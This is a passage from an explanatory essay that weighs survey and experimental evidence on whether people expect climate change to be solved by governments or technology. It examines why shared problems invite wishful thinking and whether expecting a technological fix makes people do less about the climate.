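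People's intentions to act on climate change rose in every group in both experiments, so the videos probably weren't the cause. Kube and colleagues attribute the rise to the time participants spent thinking about the consequences of climate change. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group that didn't do this. In 2020 only women's intentions rose, and in 2021 women's rose more than men's.

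### Private optimism, public despair

Psychologists sometimes call hope for oneself "private optimism" and gloom about the world "public despair". In *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022) found both in a survey of 1,145 Americans in late March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. About 36% thought they were less likely to catch the virus than other people of their age and gender, and 19% thought they were more likely to. Meanwhile, 90% rated the danger to humanity in the upper half of the scale.

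Those answers aren't directly comparable, because catching a virus is different from being endangered by it. Globig and colleagues therefore asked 683 of the same people more closely matched questions a month later. About 61% said "a person" was likely to get COVID-19, but only 31% said they themselves were.

People who thought the virus was a great danger to the population also reported following health advice more closely. Their view of their own risk made no significant difference. Globig and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of green choices. If so, a person could feel safe from climate change and still act on it for other people's sake, which would weaken the University of Gothenburg's concern that low ratings of personal risk will delay climate action. But the evidence from the pandemic is fragile because almost everyone claimed to follow the advice. In the second survey,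 only about 11 of the 683 people fell into the group that did not.

People are also hopeful about their own position and pessimistic about the world's when they think about the environment. The British Academy's *Optimism bias and climate change* cites an 18-country survey as evidence that people think they are safer than those living elsewhere and safer than future generations. It treats both beliefs as optimism, but someone who thinks she is safer than future generations expects the environment to get worse.

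The survey asked 3,232 people about the present and future state of the environment in their area, their country and the world. In 15 of the 18 countries, people thought current conditions were better near home than farther away. In all but one country they expected conditions to deteriorate, and they were no less pessimistic about their own area than about the world. People's ratings of current conditions correlated strongly with an expert panel's assessment of each country's environment, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected real differences.

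*Cross-cultural evidence for temporal pessimism about climate change harm*, a much larger study of 108,946 people, found the same expectation of decline. Participants consistently expected climate change to harm future generations more than themselves. The difference was greater among people who worried more about the climate and in richer countries. This belief is also well supported by the evidence, since warming is still increasing.

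Research is less consistent on whether people think climate change threatens distant places more than nearby ones. Tvinnereim, Lægreid and colleagues (2020), in *Climate change risk perceptions and the problem of scale*, found that earlier studies had conflicting results and that many had not ruled out other explanations. In their own survey experiment, people in all nine countries saw climate change as a greater threat to the world than to themselves. In the 18-country survey, people's forecasts did not favor home, but its questions were about the condition of places rather than threats to individuals, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

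More Americans expect global warming to harm other people than expect it to harm themselves, and the gap grows with distance in place or time. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, reports a survey of 1,068 adults interviewed in April 2026. Of these, 45% thought global warming would harm them personally at least a moderate amount. The figure was 51% for people in their community, 58% for people in the United States, 62% for people in developing countries and 68% for future generations.

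Arithmetic may explain part of this increase. If ten villages each have an independent 10% chance of flooding, the chance that at least one of them floods is about 65%. A villager can therefore think that her own village will probably stay dry and that some village in the district will probably flood. Similarly, someone who takes harm to "people in the United States" to mean harm to anyone there should give a higher answer for the country than for herself. Whatever the reason, a majority of Americans in this survey expected harm to their country.

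### Will governments or technology prevent the worst?

Most Americans don't trust governments to limit the harm from climate change. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults from March 2026. In the survey, 62% said the world's countries, including the United States, would not together do enough to avoid the worst impacts, and 25% said they would. Another 13% said the impacts were not a problem, which is optimism about the harm rather than about governments.

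In 2022, 53% had expected countries to fall short. Pessimism rose mainly among Democrats, from 51% to 69%. Kennedy and Pula point out that the Trump administration had meanwhile withdrawn the country from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions. The growing pessimism may be a reasonable response to these events. Whether the 62% are right depends on what counts as the "worst impacts", which the question did not define. If they include the loss of nearly all coral reefs, which Dawn's report associated with 2°C of warming, even the more hopeful UNEP projections support the pessimists.

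The same survey asked about technology, as did the Yale and George Mason survey a month later. The questions differed in several ways, so the headline figures of 20% and 48% don't necessarily contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W189* (2026) gives the exact wording of the first survey's question.

| Survey | Who answered | Statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March 2026 | 2,624 adults who thought climate change was already causing at least some harm in the US | 30 years from now, new technology will address most of the problems caused by climate change | 20% extremely or very likely; 44% somewhat likely; 35% not too or not at all likely |
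| Yale and George Mason, April 2026 | 1,068 adults | New technologies can solve global warming without big changes in individuals' lives | 9% strongly agree; 39% somewhat agree; 52% disagree |

The most important difference is that Pew's statement uses "will" and the Yale and George Mason statement uses "can". Someone who believes that solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants can stop global warming, but that governments will build them too slowly, would agree with the Yale and George Mason statement and reject Pew's. Only agreement with "will" is a forecast, so the 48% doesn't tell us how many people expect technology to stop global warming.

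The Yale and George Mason statement also combines two ideas: that technology can solve global warming, and that people won't have to make major changes to their lives. Someone who thinks technology will work only if people also fly less and eat less meat has to disagree with the statement, even though she has a lot of faith in technology. Pew asked about the two ideas separately, and 50% of respondents thought it extremely or very likely that major changes to everyday life would be needed.

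Pew did not put this question to people who saw little or no harm from climate change, who make up about a quarter of adults. The 20% who gave the two most confident answers therefore amount to about 15% of all adults, and we don't know how the people who weren't asked would have answered. Pew's statement was also about "addressing" most problems, which could mean better flood defences as well as lower emissions. Another 44% called the outcome "somewhat likely", so 64% of those asked thought it at least somewhat likely. It seems fair to say that few of these Americans are confident in a technological fix but most consider one possible.

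Most people around the world, like Americans, see climate change as a threat. Gallup surveyed about 140,000 people worldwide in 2025 for the World Risk Poll, which it runs for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. According to Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety*, 40% called climate change a very serious threat to their country over the next two decades and 35% called it somewhat serious. The combined 75% is the highest share since the poll began in 2019. In high-income countries, however, the share who saw a very serious threat fell from 54% in 2019 to 49% in 2025.

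These answers are evidence against the idea that most people expect climate change to be harmless. Only 15% of respondents in high-income countries said it posed no threat at all. But the answers don't show directly what people think will happen, because someone can regard a threat as very serious and still expect the world to overcome it.

### Do people underestimate how much others care?

The 2025 poll also asked people what they thought others in their country believed. In high-income countries, 49% considered climate change a very serious threat, but only 20% thought that others saw it that way. The gap was 41 points in both the United States (51% and 10%) and Portugal. No other income group had a gap of more than five points. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) concludes that people in a worried majority think they are in the minority and keep quiet, which holds back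 climate action.

These percentages are not directly comparable. As Gallup describes them, 51% is the share of Americans who see a very serious threat, while 10% is the share who believe that most other Americans see one. When opinion splits almost evenly, someone who says that most people don't see a very serious threat is barely wrong. In high-income countries as a whole, where just under half see one, that person would be right. Large majorities also believed that others in their country saw at least a somewhat serious threat. The poll therefore suggests that people underestimate each other's concern, but by less than the 41-point gap implies.

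Asking people to estimate percentages avoids this problem. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys by Tiede and colleagues that did this with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, the researchers asked participants whether they would give 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do so. 37% said they were willing, but only 4% donated. Participants guessed that 34% of the others would be willing and that 23% would donate.

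They were therefore slightly too pessimistic about what other people said, but much too optimistic about what they did. Tiede and colleagues similarly found that, across a range of policies and habits, people underestimated large percentages and overestimated small ones. The researchers think this is largely because it is hard to make estimates about large groups, which pulls guesses towards the middle. If they are right, people can underestimate public support for popular climate policies without having a low opinion of others.

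Correcting these estimates may not lead to more action. In two further surveys, Tiede and colleagues told some participants that 68% of people were willing to donate, told others that 4% had actually donated, and gave the rest no information. Hearing the 68% figure made people more likely to say they would donate, but had no obvious effect on how many donated.

Correction may still work under other conditions. One percent of household income is a lot to request in a survey, and Tiede thinks more people might have given with more time and a choice of charity. Two psychologists who did not take part in the research also commented on it. Mauro Bertolotti doubts that such simplified tasks reproduce how people decide to donate. Madalina Vlasceanu thinks people may need to hear about public support repeatedly or see it for themselves. She also expects visible behaviour, such as protesting or giving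 up meat, to influence others more than private donations do.

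## Why would people expect a shared problem to solve itself?

Most people in the surveys are worried about climate change, but a few are confident that technology will solve the problem, and many more think it might. They may believe this because they lose nothing personally by being wrong, because the belief is comforting, or because they need to feel that somebody is in charge. They may also have simply misunderstood how carbon dioxide builds up, or overestimated how often promised inventions arrive. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from other subjects, such as trade policy, house prices and theories of evolution, so applying it to climate change takes care.

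### When being wrong costs nothing

A driver who is wrong about her brakes may die, but being wrong about the climate of 2080 usually does her no harm, because the climate will be much the same whatever she believes. Suppose her choices, such as how she votes, change the outcome with a probability of one in ten million, and a bad outcome would cost her $10,000. Her mistake then costs her $10,000 / 10,000,000 on average, or a tenth of a cent. If believing that engineers will solve the problem cheers her up even slightly, that benefit outweighs the expected loss.

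Economists have long used this kind of arithmetic to explain why voters know so little. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, Caplan gives an example in which an hour of study would let you pick a candidate whose policies are worth $100 more to you. But the hour is worth only $100 multiplied by the chance that your vote decides the election, so it is worth practically nothing. Economists call the resulting lack of knowledge rational ignorance. Caplan cites figures from the 1990s showing that only 52% of American adults knew that each state has two senators.

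Ignorance alone doesn't explain optimism, though. If people guess, some will guess too high and others too low, and their errors will roughly cancel out. To explain why errors tend in one direction, Caplan proposes that people also choose how carefully to reason. When a mistake would do them little harm, they stop checking and believe whatever feels best, which he calls rational irrationality. A surgeon might like to think that he operates just as well when drunk, but lawsuits would soon ruin him, so he doesn't let himself believe it. The same surgeon can vote on the basis of silly economic theories without suffering any penalty.

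Each of these errors does little harm to the person who makes it, but together they can add up to a large public loss. In another of Caplan's examples, trade protection would make every voter $1,000 worse off, but each gets $10 worth of pleasure from believing in it. A voter gains from keeping the belief as long as −$1,000 × p + $10 > 0, where p is the chance of casting the deciding vote, so the belief is worth keeping whenever p is below 1%. Everyone therefore votes for protection and ends up $990 worse off.

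Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey that asked 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans the same questions. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions, and the public's answers leaned in consistent directions, such as against foreign trade. It is less clear whether this shows irrationality. Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), a reply to Caplan, compares his explanation to one that economists gave at a conference, that foreign aid is popular because supporting it makes people feel good. As the title suggests, voters may simply not know what economists know. Ignorance can still produce answers that lean one way if everyone hears the same misleading news.

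The fact that people lose little by being wrong also explains only why they can hold pleasant beliefs, not which beliefs they will find pleasant. In the 1996 survey, the public was gloomier than the economists. Most people thought living standards had fallen over the previous twenty years, and they doubted that the next generation would be better off. Perhaps some people enjoy foreboding, but a theory that allows for that can fit almost any belief.

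Climate opinion also fits the theory poorly. The theory implies that people should be realistic about their own lives, where they suffer for their mistakes, and hopeful about the world, where being wrong has no personal consequences. The surveys found something closer to the reverse. *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (Caplan, 2001) also treats irrationality as a normal good, which people buy more of as they get richer. If comforting beliefs about the climate worked like this, we would expect less worry in rich countries. But in Gallup's 2025 poll, people in high-income countries were more likely than people worldwide to see climate change as a very serious threat. This is only weak evidence against Caplan's view, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

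### The pleasure of looking forward

People enjoy a holiday before they leave and can dread an operation for weeks. In the model in *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), a person's happiness today depends partly on what she expects later, so overestimating her chances makes her happier now. But she also acts on her beliefs, so optimism may lead her to save too little. Her "optimal" beliefs balance these effects to make her happiest on average over her whole life.

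In this model, a little optimism nearly always makes people better off. Suppose that overestimating her future income by x% gives a woman 10x units of pleasure but loses her x² units through bad decisions. At 1% she gains 10 units and loses 1. At 5% she gains 50 and loses 25, which is her largest possible net gain. At 10% the gain and loss are both 100. The loss is small at first because a slightly wrong decision is almost as good as the best one.

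If her decisions can't affect the outcome, her optimism can't make it worse, so nothing holds that optimism back. One person thinking about the climate is nearly in that position. This model therefore predicts bias in the same situations as Caplan's, but adds that the bias will be optimistic. Brunnermeier and Parker limit this optimism by assuming that people can misjudge odds but can't believe in something they know to be impossible. A woman may overestimate her lottery ticket's chance of winning, but she can't expect to win without a ticket. Likewise, she could be too confident about cheap carbon removal, but she couldn't count on a machine she knows will never work.

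Trusting others to fix the climate may be comforting. Weijers and Agar (2023), in *Why we're seduced by climate tech*, cite research by Ojala in which young people who trusted scientists and others to solve the problem were happier and had fewer negative feelings. But cheerful people may find it easier to trust, so the trust may not have caused their happiness.

The model implies that people should be less biased when mistakes cost them more money, but in experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, higher pay made little difference. It is also puzzling how people could choose their own bias, since part of the mind would have to know the true odds to decide how far to depart from them. Brunnermeier and Parker think this happens unconsciously, and suggest that people start with an optimistic view and then think harder when more is at stake.

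An excuse can also be comforting. Somebody who flies a lot may feel better if she can tell herself that scientists disagree about global warming. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested this with 4,000 American adults. One group could take $20 that would otherwise go towards fighting climate change. They then guessed how many of 100 climate scientists doubted that humans were the main cause of global warming, and could earn money for accuracy. A control group could only divide the $20 between two climate charities, so they had no selfish choice to excuse.

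About 41% of the first group kept the money. If they had wanted an excuse, their group should have guessed that more scientists were doubtful than the control group did. Its average guess was lower, at 33 compared with 36, though chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 5.3 fewer doubters to 0.8 more, so any excuse-making effect was probably small. Stoetzer and Zimmermann also offered other participants a choice between an accurate video and one that played down climate change. About half chose the slanted one, whether or not they had been able to keep the $20. When people knew about the videos in advance, about 44% kept the money, not significantly more than the 41% who did so without knowing.

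This is good evidence against the idea that people doubt the science to excuse their own behaviour. It is weaker evidence about hopeful anticipation, because the experiment created mild guilt over $20, not dread of the future, and the economists didn't ask participants whether things would turn out well. People may also reject climate science for reasons that such a small temptation wouldn't affect. IZA, a research institute where both economists work, suggests in its summary that some people partly define themselves by not believing in climate change, and so may not care what researchers say.

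### How denial spreads

These models deal with one person at a time. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, looks at people who share a fate and have all seen the same bad news. Each of them decides whether to put effort into a joint project, at a cost c. Person i's eventual payoff, before subtracting that cost, is

U = θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e₋ᵢ]

Here eᵢ is 1 if she makes the effort and 0 if she doesn't, and e₋ᵢ is the average effort of the others. α is how much her payoff depends on her own action, and θ is what the effort is worth, which is high after good news and low or negative after bad news. When bad news arrives, she can accept it or persuade herself that the news was good. She then acts on what she believes. Until the payoff arrives, she enjoys or dreads what she expects it to be, and s is how much those feelings count.

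Suppose Mia and Tom own a seaside hotel, and each must decide whether to invest more in it. Investing costs the investor 30. If the coast is safe, each investment brings in 100, which they split equally. If the hotel is going to flood, each investment loses 100, which they also split equally. Feelings of anticipation count 0.7 times as much as the eventual payoff. A survey now shows that the hotel will flood.

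If Mia faces the news, she doesn't invest. She then loses nothing if Tom faces it too. But if Tom ignores the survey and invests, her share of his loss is 50, and dreading it costs her another 35. If Mia ignores the survey, she pays 30 to invest and looks forward to a payoff of 100, which is worth 70 to her in anticipation. The flood then costs her 50 if only she invested and 100 if they both did. Her totals are:

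| | Tom faces the news | Tom ignores the news |
|---|---|---|
| Mia faces the news | 0 | −85 |
| Mia ignores the news | −10 | −60 |

Mia is better off being realistic if Tom is, and better off ignoring the survey if he ignores it. His denial makes the truth more painful for her without making her own investment any wiser, so she has more to gain by looking away. Tom is in the same position. They can therefore get stuck in shared denial, which Bénabou calls Mutually Assured Delusion, even though each ends up 60 worse off than if both had faced the news.

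Denial limits itself when other people's mistakes are helpful. Suppose the survey instead shows that tourism will be slow, so that each investment brings in 20 instead of 100. That is still too little for a realist to invest, since her half, including the pleasure of looking forward to it, is worth only 17. If Tom is realistic, Mia gets 0 by facing the news and 50 by ignoring it. If Tom ignores the news and invests, she gets 17 by facing it and 60 by ignoring it. She still gains from ignoring it, but the gain falls from 50 to 43 because Tom's mistaken investment makes the truth easier to bear. In a group where the benefits and costs of denial are closer to equal, denial stops spreading once enough people have given in to it.

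The example assumes that Mia can fool herself completely. In Bénabou's main version, people know that they tend to ignore bad news, so they can't fully trust their own optimism. If the news is good 90% of the time and Mia always ignores it when it is bad, she can be only 90% confident that the coast is safe. Ignoring the flood survey when Tom does the same then gains her 11 instead of 25, which is still enough to tempt her. In this version, shared realism and shared denial are both stable for some values of s whenever

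(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the chance of good news and θ_H and θ_L are the values of effort after good and bad news. For the flooded hotel, the left side is 0.1 × 200 = 20 and the right side is 0.5 × 100 = 50. The right side is the harm that other people's mistakes do to each person, so shared denial is a particular danger when people's fates are closely tied.

Bénabou cites global warming as a problem that leaves people dependent on others' judgement, since one person can hardly affect it and nobody can escape it. Other people's emissions also make things worse for everyone, as Tom's investment did for Mia after the flood survey. The model implies that a worse forecast can push a realistic group into denial when people depend heavily on each other or good news had seemed very likely. In other conditions, it can shock a group out of denial. In organisations, denial also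 tends to spread from managers to workers, because a manager's mistakes can put workers out of a job, while a worker's mistakes do the manager little harm.

The evidence that people in groups fool themselves is stronger than the evidence that they do it for the reason Bénabou gives. He cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell when prices began to fall. Since they risked their own money, they probably believed that prices would hold. But the study doesn't show that one manager's denial caused another's.

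*Selective Information Sharing and Group Delusion* (Suvorov, van de Ven and Villeval, 2024) reports an experiment in which people told their teammates good news about their own performance more often than bad news. The teams became overconfident because listeners didn't allow for the bad news they weren't hearing. Here, optimism spread without anyone having to ignore bad news they had seen, unlike in Bénabou's model.

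The climate surveys don't seem to show widespread denial either. In Bénabou's model, denial is most tempting when people expect others to do too little. Most Americans expect this of the world's countries, yet few deny that there is a problem. The model may better fit smaller groups whose members have a lot to lose together, such as the workers and shopkeepers of a coal town.

### Needing someone to be in charge

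People dislike feeling that events are random. According to compensatory control theory, when they lose control of their own lives they look for order elsewhere, such as in religion, government or science. Someone who feels powerless about the climate might take comfort in the idea that science always advances, without examining any particular technology.

In *Attitudes Towards Science*, Rutjens, Heine and colleagues (2018) review experiments, many of them their own, on how people respond to feeling less in control. To lower people's sense of control, the researchers asked them to recall an unpleasant situation that they couldn't control, and then to give three reasons why the future is uncontrollable. Afterwards, participants were more likely to prefer intelligent design to Darwin's theory, which the researchers had described as a random process. This effect disappeared when the researchers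 offered a version of evolution that followed predictable laws. People seemed to want order, whether it came from God or from science. In five further studies, people who had thought about losing control also became keener on theories that divide grief, Alzheimer's disease or moral development into neat stages.

The experiments on progress are the most relevant to climate change. After the same exercise, people believed more strongly in scientific and technological progress, argued harder against an essay that questioned it, and were more willing to invest in research on nanotechnology and stem cells. Airline passengers in flight, who have no control over the plane, also believed in progress more strongly. The effect seems to work in the other direction too, since people who read a fake newspaper article about rapid scientific progress saw the world as more orderly than people who read that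 progress was limited.

These findings help explain faith in a technological fix, but people can believe in progress without expecting it to solve climate change in time. The plane passengers may also have been influenced by their surroundings, since a plane is a good example of technology. And losing control doesn't always make people trust science. Rutjens and colleagues mention experiments in which it made people see conspiracies. They also mention work by Feinberg and Willer in which gloomy messages about global warming threatened people's sense of order and made them less likely to accept that humans cause it. Because the theory can explain both trusting engineers and dismissing climatologists, it is hard to use it to predict what a frightened person will do.

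System justification is a narrower idea, which Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith applied to environmental problems in 2010. It holds that people want to see the existing social and economic order as fair and dependable. Climate change challenges that view because the damage comes from ordinary industry, farming and travel. People can protect the system by denying the problem or by expecting a solution that leaves the system as it is. Many climate technologies seem to offer such a solution. Weijers and Agar point out that these technologies often fit easily into a market economy and don't require people to live differently. They cite research by Bain and colleagues in which even people who denied that humans cause climate change supported funding for some of these projects when they heard them described as technological innovation.

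Political differences are consistent with this but don't prove it. A meta-analysis cited by Rutjens and colleagues found that political conservatives are more sceptical about climate change, while other research found no such link for genetically modified food. Conservatives may be defending the economic system, or they may object to the taxes and regulations that climate policy would bring. Most Americans doubt that governments will do enough, so faith in existing institutions doesn't seem widespread.

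### Mistakes that need no wish

Even people who don't want to be comforted can still be too optimistic if they misunderstand how carbon dioxide accumulates. The atmosphere is like a bath in which emissions are the tap, and the oceans and plants that absorb carbon dioxide are the drain. If the tap pours in 40 litres a minute and the drain removes 20, the water rises by 20 litres a minute. Turning the tap down to 30 slows the rise to 10 litres a minute, but the water stops rising only when the tap is down to 20.

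Sterman and Booth Sweeney argued in 2007 that people misread accumulation of this kind and think that steady emissions mean a steady climate. The mistake is easy to make because many everyday things respond immediately, as when turning down a radio makes the room quieter.

UNEP estimates that every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.1°C. Emissions are now about 40 billion tonnes a year, so we can estimate how warm the planet would be in 2100 if emissions took different paths from 2026.

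| Path of emissions | Total emitted by 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 40 billion tonnes a year | 2,960 | 2.9°C |
| Halved immediately, then steady | 1,480 | 2.1°C |
| Falling evenly to zero by 2066 | 800 | 1.8°C |

These rough calculations leave out methane and other gases, but they show that steady emissions would take warming from 1.4°C to about 2.9°C, and that even halving emissions immediately would only slow the rise.

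This mistake makes waiting for a technological fix look harmless, though it doesn't make anyone believe in one. Thirty more years of steady emissions would add about 0.6°C, but someone who thinks steady emissions mean a steady climate would expect an invention in 2060 to be nearly as good as one in 2030. The mistake also fits the surveys better than general denial does, since a person can be very worried about climate change and still think there is plenty of time.

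People may also expect a solution because they remember problems that technology has already solved. Weijers and Agar call the belief that any technology we can imagine must be close "horizon bias", and attribute it to selective memory. People remember the end of smallpox and the Moon landings, but forget the flying cars and lunar settlements that never came. Suppose 20 inventions were promised and 5 arrived. Someone who remembers all 5 successes but only 3 of the 15 failures will think that 5 out of 8 promised inventions arrive, or 63%, when the true figure is 25%. She can make this mistake even if she has no wish to believe it.

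Weijers and Agar's article is an opinion piece and reports no data on what people remember. They also point out that companies seeking investment and subsidies have good reason to overpromise, so the public may be drawing sensible conclusions from exaggerated claims. Remembering past successes isn't a mistake in itself, since whether it leads to good forecasts depends on how often promised technologies have arrived.

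### How to tell the explanations apart

All these explanations predict that some people will be too hopeful, so finding another optimist doesn't help us choose between them. They differ in what they predict would change an optimist's mind.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remedy if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap error | People judge the climate more accurately when they have money riding on the answer | Hold people to their forecasts |
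| Comfort | People become more hopeful when they are more afraid, even with the same information | Give people something useful to do about the danger |
| Spreading denial | People look away when they learn that others are ignoring the danger, but only if this makes things worse for them | Protect dissenters and get leaders to face the news |
| Need for order | Losing control of something unrelated makes people expect a climate fix | Give people more say, and institutions they have reason to trust |
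| Misread accumulation | People make the same mistake about bathtubs and bank accounts | Teach the arithmetic |
| Extrapolation | People lower their estimates when they see which promised inventions failed | Publish the failures with the successes |

Paying people for accuracy is not a decisive test, because it could also lead someone who has made an honest mistake to look up the answer. A better experiment would raise the reward without giving people access to new information. If they then became more accurate, they must have been reasoning carelessly or wishfully before.

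The bathtub allows a cleaner comparison because people don't have strong feelings about its water level. Researchers could give the same people the same problem twice, once about a bath and once about the climate. People who got both wrong probably don't understand accumulation. If people got the bath right but the climate wrong, and their climate mistakes were mostly on the hopeful side, wishful thinking would be a better explanation. Researchers would have to check that the climate question wasn't harder to follow.

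The wrong remedy could make things worse. A lesson showing that steady emissions lead to 2.9°C of warming would help someone who had misunderstood the arithmetic, but it might frighten someone who was already avoiding the subject. Reassurance might help the frightened person face the problem, but it would leave the person who had misunderstood the arithmetic thinking there was no hurry. In the 2021 experiment by Kube and colleagues, people accepted bad news about the climate about as readily as good news, so plain information seems a reasonable place to start for many of them.

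## Does expecting a technological fix make people do less?

People who expect engineers to solve climate change may see less point in giving up flights or paying a carbon tax. They do report doing less about the climate, but it is harder to show that the expectation is the reason. In the largest experiments, telling people about particular technologies caused almost no drop in their effort.

### Reading that science will cope

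Meijers and Rutjens (2014) argue in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* that the media discourage green behaviour by overstating what science can do. They base this on four experiments, which Rutjens describes in detail in his doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012).

In three of the experiments, participants read one of two fake newspaper articles, both 420 words long and laid out like a popular Dutch news site. The optimistic version described science as advancing fast, with treatments for cancer and HIV improving and electric cars and floating cities providing answers to climate change. The sceptical version described the same diseases as still hard to fight and the inventions as not yet enough, since electric cars need energy too.

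The prediction came from compensatory control theory. If scientific progress makes the world seem under control, people should feel less need to create order themselves, and Meijers and Rutjens think behaving sustainably is one way to do that. The first experiment tested only whether the articles changed how random life seemed. In the second, which did not mention science, participants rearranged jumbled words into sentences about either order or chaos, such as "the meeting proceeds chaotically", and then answered questions about the environment.

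In the third study, participants read an article, answered similar questions, and chose items on an imaginary shopping trip. Each of the six products had one organic option. In the fourth study, participants imagined managing a polluting factory and decided how much of the time to run its filters. Each extra 10% of the time cost €0.2 million.

| Participants | Outcome | After optimistic article or orderly words | After sceptical article or chaotic words | Difference in standard deviations |
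|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Sense that life is random (1–7) | 3.49 | 4.01 | 0.5 |
| 106 | Green attitudes and intentions (1–7) | 4.97 | 5.35 | 0.5 |
| 41 | Green attitudes and intentions (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.95 | 1.0 |
| The same 41 | Organic products chosen, out of 6 | 1.95 | 3.10 | 0.6 |
| 84, half of them compared here | Time running the filters | 70% | 83% | 0.8 |

All the differences went the way Meijers and Rutjens predicted, although the one for organic products narrowly missed statistical significance. The other half of the factory managers had first recalled a recent event that they fully controlled. The article made no significant difference to how often they ran the filters, which was 76% of the time after the optimistic version and 72% after the sceptical one. This fits the theory, since people who already feel in control have less need to restore order.

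It is less clear that optimism did any harm. Nobody read a neutral article, so the gap could mean that the optimistic version discouraged people, that the sceptical version spurred them on, or both. The factory experiment suggests that the sceptical version spurred them on. Only one of its four groups stood out, the people who read the sceptical article without first recalling a time when they were in control. Those who read the optimistic article behaved much like those who had recalled such a time. This is only a hint, because recalling control isn't the same as reading something neutral.

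The effect of the articles may have a simpler explanation. Someone who has just read that inventions won't be enough may conclude that her own behaviour matters more, whatever she feels about chaos. This can't explain the effect of the jumbled sentences, which contained no information about the climate, but that effect was modest and came from a single experiment.

The effects are probably smaller than those in the table. With 41 people split about equally into two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a sample this small can detect a moderate effect only when chance exaggerates it. When the researchers repeated the attitude questions in the fourth experiment, the gap between the articles fell from 1.0 to about 0.7. The participants were also young, at least 70% of them in each experiment were women, and neither the shopping nor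 the filters cost them anything. Other researchers need to test the idea with a neutral article, several hundred ordinary adults and choices that cost participants money.

### People who already expect a fix

*Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review), uses a survey of 23,395 people from the Netherlands. It defines techno-optimism as the belief that technological innovation alone is enough to address climate change. It estimates that this belief makes people 18.7% less likely (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 20.7%) to be willing to give 1% of their monthly household income to fight climate change.

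The abstract doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If 60% of other people were willing, a drop of 18.7 points would leave 41% of techno-optimists willing, while a drop of 18.7% would leave 49%. The effect was much smaller among people on the political right, who were already very unwilling to contribute and so had little room to become less willing.

Another preprint, *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, covers 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. It defines techno-optimists as people who believe technology will "largely" solve the problems caused by climate change, a weaker belief than the Dutch one. These scientists were 28% less likely than others to take civic action on the climate and 20% less likely to have made lifestyle changes that greatly reduce emissions. Techno-optimism was most common in the applied and natural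 sciences and among scientists with right-leaning views.

Both surveys show that techno-optimists differ from other people, but techno-optimism may not be the cause. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half dislike taxes, and views about technology don't affect anyone's willingness to contribute to climate action. Of the 100 who dislike taxes, 60 are techno-optimists, and 20% of techno-optimists and others alike would contribute. Of the remaining 100, 20 are techno-optimists, and 60% of both groups would contribute. In total, 24 of the 80 techno-optimists (30%) would contribute, compared with 56 of the 120 others (47%). This 17-point gap exists only because a larger share of the techno-optimists dislike taxes.

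The Dutch researchers tried to deal with this problem with a structural causal model. In this method, researchers draw a diagram of what influences what, use it to decide which differences between people to adjust for, and then compare techno-optimists with otherwise similar people. In the imaginary case, they would compare people who dislike taxes only with each other, and the gap would vanish. But they can adjust only for things they have measured, and if the diagram is wrong, the answer can be wrong too. Campagnola, Sergi and Sironi (2026) say that research on climate attitudes and behaviour has a "clear lack" of credible ways to account for differences that nobody measured.

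The direction of influence in the diagram is also an assumption. A man who doesn't want to give up flying on holiday may decide that clean planes are coming. His unwillingness would then explain his techno-optimism, and a single survey would show the same gap. The experiment by Stoetzer and Zimmermann found little sign that people doubt climate scientists in order to excuse themselves, but it did not test faith in technology. Surveying the same people several times would let researchers see whether the belief or the inaction came first.

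A chemist who develops batteries has good reason to be hopeful about them, and she may see her research as her contribution. She could then campaign less than a sociologist without doing less about the climate.

People can also say they are willing to pay without paying, and most of those who said so in the surveys by Tiede and colleagues did not donate. If techno-optimists are just more candid about not wanting to pay, the gap between them and other people could be much smaller in actual payments than in stated willingness.

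Even a large effect on techno-optimists might not change overall willingness to contribute much. In the Pew survey, about 15% of American adults were confident that technology would address most of the problem. If the Dutch figure of 18.7 is in percentage points, is entirely causal, and holds for these Americans too, their confidence would lower the share of all adults willing to contribute by about 3 points (0.15 × 18.7).

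### Telling people about geoengineering

In an experiment, researchers can avoid the surveys' problems by choosing at random who learns about a possible fix. Most researchers have used carbon removal or solar geoengineering as the fix. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by brightening clouds over the sea.

Critics worry that such technologies create a moral hazard, meaning that people take less care because they expect a remedy. A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to buy a smoke alarm, and a public that hears about a backup plan for the climate may care less about emissions. But the news could have the opposite effect. People who hear that scientists are seriously discussing how to dim the sun may conclude that climate change must be bad, and those who find the idea frightening may want to cut emissions so that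 nobody has to try it.

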